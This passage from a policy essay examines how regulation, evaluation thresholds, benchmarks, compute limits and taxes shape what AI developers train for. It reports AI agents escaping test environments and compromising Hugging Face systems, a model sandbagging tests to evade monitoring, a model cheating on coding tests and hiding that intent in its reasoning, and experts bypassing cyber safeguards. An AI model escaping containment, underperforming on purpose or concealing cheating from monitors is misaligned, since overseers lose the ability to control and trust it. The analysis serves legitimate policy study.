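The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has strong powers on paper. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that investigations were possible,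 but also that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk but does not choose a test or set a pass mark. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert help with certain weapons, an attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

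Each large company must publish a framework that explains which thresholds it uses and how it will respond to the results, and must then follow it. It also publishes summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and sends the state regular summaries about models it uses internally. The internal summaries reduce the advantage of keeping a model inside the company, though the company only has to inform the state, not get its permission. A threshold binds the company only until it rewrites the framework, which it can do if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

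The fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation in California, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2025 was about $9 billion, or roughly $1 million an hour. If these laws change allocation, they will probably do so much more through publicity, lawsuits or the company's wish to keep its word than through the fines.

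New York and Illinois do more to check what companies report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rulemaking power in the state's financial regulator. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent third-party audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor examines whether the company complies, so a company with a high threshold could pass without changing its training.

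Supporters of this approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good tests into law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but starting there means that, for now, these laws give companies little direct reason to train their models differently.

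### Case-by-case reviews in the United States

The federal government has no general testing law, but it intervened in two releases in June 2026. President Trump's June 2 executive order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

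Later that month, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites a reported staff memo in which Sam Altman said that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. The government had blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable earlier in June over the same concern about cyber attacks. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), it did so through a Commerce Department letter requiring export licences for Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards.

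Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime without defined standards. If a company doesn't know what score or safeguard would have brought approval, it has no specific level of ability to train towards or stay below. It can expect a delay if its model is good at cyber attack, and can prepare by building safeguards and talking to officials early. Altman hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks, and a delay that short is unlikely to make a company give up part of its model's coding ability. The government finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Published standards would give companies a clearer incentive, but would also make it easier to train for the test.

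The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a covered model before release, with the option of another 30. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

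Anthropic's draft bill would require testing by the developer and regular review by registered outside evaluators. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a high threshold would seldom affect an ordinary release, so it would barely change the comparison of costs.

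Neither proposal was law at the end of November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### Did a threshold change how OpenAI trained Astra?

The best-documented case of a developer reaching a serious threshold involves a rule the company wrote for itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cyber attack, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and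 build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

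The threshold was only one reason OpenAI's training slowed that summer. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a cyber evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause specifically to the incident, and reports that the large run restarted on August 28. The threshold's separate effect is clearest in the August 7 pause and in an added rule that OpenAI must monitor Astra whenever the model uses tools.

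OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect security restrictions. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

OpenAI has not reported training Astra less in cyber attack or coding. The outside security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 offensive challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, although neither solved any in the hardest group. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. Judging by what OpenAI has published, the threshold led to more safety training, tighter security and narrower access, while the underlying ability rose.

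We would expect this from the invented lab's costs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* suggested, about an earlier OpenAI model, that cyber risk may rise through general progress in reasoning, coding and long tasks, even if nobody trains specifically for attack. If so, OpenAI would have had to hold back the skills its customers value most to limit that risk. It also wants defenders to use Astra's cyber abilities, so it had a reason to keep those abilities and control who gets access.

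The safeguards used a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Suppose the invented lab spends 100 of its 150 units of reinforcement learning compute on running the model's attempts. Monitoring all of them would take another 20 units, or two fifths of the lab's safety budget. A threshold can therefore shift a noticeable amount of compute towards safety without reducing the dangerous ability.

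OpenAI could discover that Astra might be Critical only after training it to that level. A test at release comes even later and can, at most, influence the next model's training. Tests during training, such as those in the EU Code, shorten this delay, but an ability can still appear between two tests. The developer also has to run those tests safely, as the escape during the July evaluation showed.

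Since companies tend to respond with safeguards, outsiders need to know whether the safeguards work. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a general way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not obliged to follow AISI's advice. A regulator in that position can't insist on the more expensive safeguards that would give a company reason to train differently.

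Some models may also be able to hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* goes further, saying the model began to recognise when it was being watched. OpenAI says these findings came largely from instructing the model to evade its monitors, which makes them weaker evidence than spontaneous deception would be. Hiding an ability lowers a model's score, so the findings don't cast doubt on Astra's Critical designation. They matter more for a future model that scores just below a threshold, because its low score would no longer be good evidence that it lacked the ability.

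### How SWE-bench attracted training effort

A test can also draw effort towards the ability it measures, if a high score brings developers customers and prestige instead of restrictions. A clear example is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They collected 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and must write a fix, which automatic tests then check. The best model in the original study solved about 2 percent of the problems.

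In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that professional programmers had screened for fairness. GPT-4o solved 33 percent of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers put these scores near the top of their announcements, and buyers could compare models by a single number.

SWE-bench also became a pattern for training, because its automatic tests could score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as easily as they could score a finished model. In 2024, Jiayi Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 similar tasks for training. The following year, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-smith, a method for producing such tasks automatically, along with about 50,000 examples. Both projects are direct evidence that people put work into the kind of task SWE-bench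 measures.

How much of the rise SWE-bench caused is harder to establish. Companies wanted coding assistants anyway, and coding suits reinforcement learning because its results can be checked automatically. SWE-bench probably influenced which coding tasks developers trained models on more than whether they trained them on coding at all. It favoured repairing existing Python projects over designing new software or working in less common languages.

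In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in all, make up 16 percent of the full set. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

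A score on such a test can rise because the model has become a better programmer, because it has memorized the published repair, or because it has learned what the faulty tests accept. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which. If a benchmark is used to steer training, some of the effort it attracts may therefore go into fitting the benchmark's quirks. The coding gains were still partly real, since models trained on tasks of this kind also improved on other benchmarks, as in the experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code.

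Tests of dangerous abilities can attract effort in the same way. *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of this material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. A high score may give security customers a reason to buy the model and a regulator a reason to restrict it. The test could therefore encourage or deter training, depending on whether the customers or the regulator matter more to the company. A public agency could make the test less attractive to train for by keeping its hardest attack tasks private and publishing only whether a model crossed the threshold.

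### Official benchmarks for forecasting and defence

A government could try to attract effort to a neglected area by publishing a benchmark and ranking models on it. Forecasting suits this well in one respect, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about next month's inflation or election. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, already uses such questions and continually adds new ones.

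The difficulty is that luck affects each answer. Benchmarks often use the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 percent, and one model gives it 70 percent while another gives it 60. The first model's expected score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.22. But the difference on a single question varies by much more than this 0.01 gap, because the second model scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. It takes about 340 independent questions like this one for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common standard for telling a real difference from chance.

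A benchmark can easily include that many questions, and an agency could use them to rank finished models a few times a year. For training, however, a developer wants thousands of scores a day. Developers could train models on questions about past events whose outcomes are missing from the models' existing training data, but they would have to make sure that the data contained no later text. It would therefore be easier to rank models well with a forecasting benchmark than to train them well with one, whereas SWE-bench was good for both.

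Defensive software work is easier to score. A benchmark could give a model a program with a security flaw and check automatically that its repair removes the flaw and leaves the program working. This benchmark would share most of what made SWE-bench attractive, including customers who want the result. To limit how much it also improves models' ability to attack software, the benchmark could provide the location of each flaw and score only the repair, though this might not help much, since a model has to understand how a flaw works to repair it well.

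An official ranking would probably have the most influence where developers already see some commercial value and need only an agreed way to compare models, as with defensive repair. The market for forecasting is less certain, so a ranking alone may attract a few specialist teams without changing how the largest developers divide their training effort. No public benchmark seems to have been enough on its own to create a major priority that companies had no other reason to pursue.

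An agency would also have to maintain the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified began with problems that paid programmers had screened, but OpenAI didn't publish its audit of the remaining faults until 18 months later. An official version would need fresh problems, private test sets and regular checks that the scoring accepts correct answers. This work takes the same kind of specialists that regulators need to test for dangerous abilities, so agencies would have to decide which job comes first.

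## Legal limits on training for particular capabilities

Developers test a finished model after they have already put in the training effort. A legislature could intervene earlier by forbidding certain training runs or requiring a licence for them. The main AI laws in the EU and the US states do neither for any particular capability, so most of the limits discussed here come from bills, proposals and company practices. Anyone drafting such a limit must first define the training runs it covers.

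### Purpose, data or ability

A law can define a forbidden training run by the developer's goal, by what goes into the training, or by what the model can do afterwards. The choice matters for coding models because customers pay for them to write and repair software, but developers also use them to build the next models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its R&D, which Scripps News explains as taking a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. A legislature that wanted to forbid training that automates AI research would have to decide whether the ban covers a model like this.

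A law that depends on purpose requires a regulator to prove what the developer intended, and it works best when a tool has almost no legitimate use. For example, a British bill introduced in 2025 created an offence covering image generators made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. A coding model nearly always has an honest commercial purpose as well as any prohibited one. Anthropic's S-1 might be evidence of a second purpose, since thezvi reads it as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it automates its own research. But a company that expected prosecution would describe its plans differently.

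The Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals with a similar problem, lets a state keep toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but only in types and amounts that fit those purposes. A regulator could likewise compare a lab's practice tasks with the product it claims to be building. A lab that said it was making an assistant for web designers would struggle to explain why it had thousands of tasks on speeding up language model training.

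A rule about data avoids the question of intent, and an inspector can apply it before the run starts. It suits biology, where O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge by filtering the training text. It works less well for coding, because ordinary programming practice also improves AI research ability. Suppose 10 of the invented lab's 90 units of coding practice imitate AI research, and the law requires the lab to spend them on ordinary programming instead. In the linear model, AI research ability goes from 10 + 80r to 90r. If r is 0.8, it falls only from 74 to 72, and if r is 0.2, it falls from 26 to 18. Nobody has published a measurement of this r. The experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code suggests that it isn't small, because coding practice mainly taught that model to finish long tasks.

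A rule that limits a model's abilities would cover the coding model regardless of the developer's intentions or training data. But a developer could break the law before finding out that it had done so, so it would have to test the model during training and stop when the score approached the limit. Such a rule is also hard to keep narrow, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A strict limit on AI research ability might forbid most of the leading general models.

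### Thresholds counted in operations

Most laws and bills avoid some of these difficulties by first setting a minimum size. For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

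President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training used primarily biological sequence data, such as genetic or protein sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The costs below use the earlier assumptions of 30 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

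| Rule | Threshold in operations | Rough cost of such a run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological sequence models | 10²³ | $190,000 | Reporting (revoked) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ | $19 million | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 2023 US order, other models | 10²⁶ | $190 million | Reporting (revoked) |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the order's general one and a hundred times lower than the EU's, because a specialised model can become powerful in its field with far less compute. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the biological threshold but only a tenth of the EU's. The EU threshold may not apply to such a model at any size, because it covers general-purpose models and a system that only designs proteins probably isn't one.

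The order thus combined a size limit with a rule about data, but the word "primarily" left a gap. A developer could mix sequences into a larger body of ordinary text, and the higher threshold would apply. A law that set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on code would have the same gap. It would cover specialised coding models but miss a general assistant that learned to program from a minority of its data.

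Thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took at least 10²⁵. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, though Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket.

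The number of operations used in a training run does not indicate which capability the run will produce. It is more useful for exempting small developers than for identifying dangerous training, so a law aimed at one capability needs an additional condition.

### Forethought's proposal

Forethought proposes restricting training runs based on both their size and their aim. Only an international project could conduct runs that exceed a high size threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could continue with other large runs, and governments would subsidise the development of the most helpful abilities.

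The focus on AI research follows from Forethought's prediction that once AI can fully automate this research, each advance will speed up the next and progress will become extremely fast. Governments would then have little time to respond, systems that were easy to control might soon give way to systems that are not, and a small lead could become a decisive one. If the prediction is right, delaying this ability would also delay many of the other dangers.

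Under one version of the limit, a company needs permission for every training run above the threshold. It gets permission if the project trusts it, it accepts oversight, and it promises not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under the other version, nobody needs permission, but it is illegal to make a model above the threshold that does meaningfully improve this automation. Forethought calls the permission version more restrictive and the prohibition version riskier.

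The permission version relies on the company's stated aims, so a lab could get approval for a programming assistant that later led a quarter of its research. Under the prohibition, the lab would break the law by making such a model, even if it intended only to sell a programming assistant.

Forethought thinks the restrictions are enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford training runs of this size. Supervisors could work inside each company, or the project could test the models at regular intervals during training. Whistleblowers could expose a company that cheated, which could then face severe penalties, including a ban on further training and possibly jail for those responsible. Companies that complied could still earn large profits from other AI.

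The argument from small numbers holds as long as the threshold stays high and dangerous models stay expensive to train, though DeepSeek's V3 shows that the cost of training a model with a given ability can fall quickly. The argument from profit is weaker, because a company that held back everything useful for AI research would probably lose much of its coding revenue too. Regulators would also need some proof of what a training run contained to enforce the limits.

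A reader of the proposal objected that it would be hard to draw a "bright line" around AI that can meaningfully do AI research by itself. Forethought answers that the law doesn't need one, because financial fraud is illegal even though no statute can list every form of it. But fraud usually involves an intention to deceive, which a court can look for in an unclear case. The comparison therefore gives more support to a ban on trying to automate AI research than to a ban on making a model that turns out to do so.

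*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise threshold. Under its test, AI agents automate most of a lab's internal research and engineering if the lab would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. For example, a lab has crossed the threshold if giving up the agents would cut output by 40 percent and the layoffs would cut it by 30 percent.

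This definition is much clearer than "meaningfully automate", but it describes how much a lab depends on its agents rather than a property of a model. The same model could cross the threshold at one company and not at another, and nobody could make the estimate until staff had worked with the model for some time. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. A licensing body could probably work with such a definition, since it can question a company before a training run and attach conditions, but the definition would be a poor basis for a criminal charge.

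### The Sanders–Casar bill and a treaty proposal

Other proposals cover far more training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on all systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter.

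Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

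The bill bases the pause on an operation count and the permanent bans on what a system can do. The pause is easy to apply to the coding model because development must stop above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the model is for. The bans are harder to apply. Almost any current chatbot can deceive a person if instructed to, so a ban on systems with that ability, read literally, could cover most of the market.

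The definition of superintelligence has already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models might have met that description. The summary also assigns the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That may be harder than it sounds, because a little further training can undo existing methods of suppressing what a model knows.

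Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. The sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

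A national pause would not stop developers abroad, so the bill directs the government to seek international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The agreement would limit the scale of training by setting thresholds on the number of operations used, and members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking their use. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but current, safe applications would remain available.

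Forethought objects that broad limits hold back the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous. Its own plan would allow a large forecasting model to go ahead, but the Sanders–Casar pause would not. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he expects medical breakthroughs from it, and many specialised medical systems fall well below 10²⁵ operations. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much gains in forecasting ability carry over to AI research. If little carries over, the narrow limit preserves a great deal of value. Otherwise, it will either fail to hold back AI research or forbid nearly as much as the broad limit.

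### Limits on what training may reward

A law could also restrict how a developer scores a model's attempts, without restricting data or abilities. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. In a voluntary example of such a restriction, OpenAI tries to hide this text from the automated graders that determine rewards during reinforcement learning.

The reason for one such limit comes from a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. The model sometimes cheated, such as by making a program quit before the tests had run. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. The team then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated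 but no longer wrote about it.

A legislature could make this practice law by barring developers from basing any reward on the content of a model's reasoning. An inspector could check much of this in the scoring code, without judging the developer's motives or testing for a dangerous ability. The rule would work imperfectly, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and rewarding innocent-looking answers may teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning too. The rule also wouldn't limit any capability, so a developer could train a coding model that speeds up AI research without breaking it. But people would keep a way of noticing when such a model misbehaves.

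### What happens when a law caps one input

A developer limited in one input can use more of another. Suppose each doubling of either pretraining or reinforcement learning adds 4 points to the invented lab's test scores, and a law halves its pretraining from 150 units to 75. The lab loses 4 points. If it moves the spare 75 units to reinforcement learning, increasing it from 150 units to 225, the lab regains about 2.3 points. Better algorithms could make up the remaining 1.7.

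American export rules affected how DeepSeek directed its engineering effort. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the computing speed of its leading chip but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips and wrote software that reduced the traffic between them. A year after introducing the restrictions, the United States removed link speed from the criteria, which brought the H800 under the rules.

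A shortage of chips can redirect developers' effort without a law. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue OpenAI's earlier trend. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Researchers had meanwhile found ways to get more performance from the same compute, so GPT-5 could be more capable than its predecessor despite a smaller pretraining run.

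A cap on a physical input leaves companies even more room to adjust. Another bill, which Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Companies could still move compute in their existing data centres from customers to research, or build abroad. The treaty proposal deals with substitution more directly because it restricts research as well as the size of training runs, though it is much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

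### Perplexity as a shared measure

One way around substitution is to limit a result of training instead of an input. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed doing this with perplexity, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the usual definition is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

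Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 percent, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 2.5 equally likely options. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss measured on text that the developer has kept out of the training data.

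OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These were measured on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The paper says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at a log-perplexity of 0.76.

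Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One milestone would be a new method to succeed chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Some research supports the idea. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks when they had reached the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level. A developer can also monitor perplexity throughout a run and stop at the limit, and perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which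 an operation count misses.

But Du and colleagues compared models that shared the same training text, basic design and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Competing companies' models differ in all three. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte in future, which scores models per byte of text rather than per token, so token size no longer matters.

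A larger problem is that the measure leaves out much of the progress in AI. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The graph also puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 close together, though they are about a year apart. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users on its release, and You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

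The flat stretch of the graph may still understate how much pretraining improved. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If the new tokens were 10 percent longer on average, a score of 0.91 would equal about 0.83 on the old ones. Toby Ord, a researcher who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. The graph also doesn't show progress from reaching the same perplexity with a smaller and cheaper model. There is therefore good evidence that post-training drove most of the gains in those years, but not that pretraining stood still.

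During this period, a legal limit on perplexity set slightly below GPT-4's score might have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model that reasons at length and writes software. Pretraining has mattered more since GPT-5.3, with scores falling below 0.8, so a limit set today would probably restrict more than it would have then. It would also give developers a reason to score badly. A lab could leave most code out of pretraining, stay above a limit measured on code, and teach the model to program afterwards. A coding model that speeds up AI research could therefore comply with the limit unless a second measure covered post-training. Pachocki has not said what that measure would be.

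## What taxes, subsidies and purchase promises did to research in other industries

A law that forbids certain training runs only works if lawmakers can define those runs in advance. A government can instead leave the choice to developers and change what each kind of research costs or earns. It can tax work it wants less of, subsidise work it wants more of, or promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. Governments have used these tools for decades in medicine and energy, and economists have measured some of the effects on research.

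### How expected profit directs research

The theory behind these tools is called directed technical change. It assumes that companies put their researchers where they expect the most profit, so the direction of technology depends on prices and demand as well as scientific opportunity. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two forces. The price effect favors technologies for scarce inputs, because goods made with those inputs sell at higher prices. The market size effect favors technologies for abundant inputs, because more people will use them. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another.

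Past research also affects which technologies companies try to improve. In a model by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, researchers can improve either clean or polluting machines, and taxes can influence which they choose. *Transition to Clean Technology*, by Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues (2014), adds that when the polluting technology starts ahead, clean technology needs several advances before it can compete, which discourages companies from trying. Taxes and subsidies can still bring about a transition in their model, but usually a slow one.

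A small example gives a sense of the sizes involved. A firm gains 2V√e from e units of research effort, where V reflects how valuable success would be. The square root means that four times the effort brings only twice the gain. Each unit costs c(1 + t), where t is the tax rate, or a negative number for a subsidy. The firm adds effort until the next unit earns only what it costs:

V ÷ √e = c(1 + t), so e = (V ÷ (c(1 + t)))²

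With V = 10 and c = 1, the firm chooses 100 units of effort. A 10 percent tax cuts this to about 83 units, and a 10 percent subsidy raises it to about 123. A purchase promise instead raises V, the value of success. If V rises by 10 percent, effort rises to 121 units.

These figures depend on how quickly returns diminish. If the firm's gain rose with the logarithm of effort, as test scores roughly do during reinforcement learning, the same tax would cut effort by 9 percent and the subsidy would raise it by 11 percent. Revenue may not follow test scores, so nobody can work out the right figure for AI from a training curve.

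### When the supply of compute is fixed

The example assumes that the firm can buy as much effort as it wants at the same price. But AI chips are scarce, and developers contract for them a year or more ahead, so total compute is nearly fixed in the short run. Its price then adjusts until demand equals supply. The table applies the formula to two equally valuable research areas, A and B, which start with 100 units each.

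| Policy | A and B, unlimited supply | A and B, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% tax on A | 83 and 100 | 90 and 110 |
| 10% subsidy for B | 100 and 123 | 90 and 110 |
| 10% tax on both | 83 and 83 | 100 and 100 |
| 10% subsidy for both | 123 and 123 | 100 and 100 |

When the supply of compute is fixed, taxing both areas does not change research. The pre-tax price of compute falls by about 9 percent, so users pay the same as before and chip owners bear the tax. Subsidising both raises the price by about 11 percent, and the owners keep the money. A policy aimed at one area moves effort between the two without changing the total. Taxing A has almost the same effect on research as subsidising B, though the tax raises public money and the subsidy spends it.

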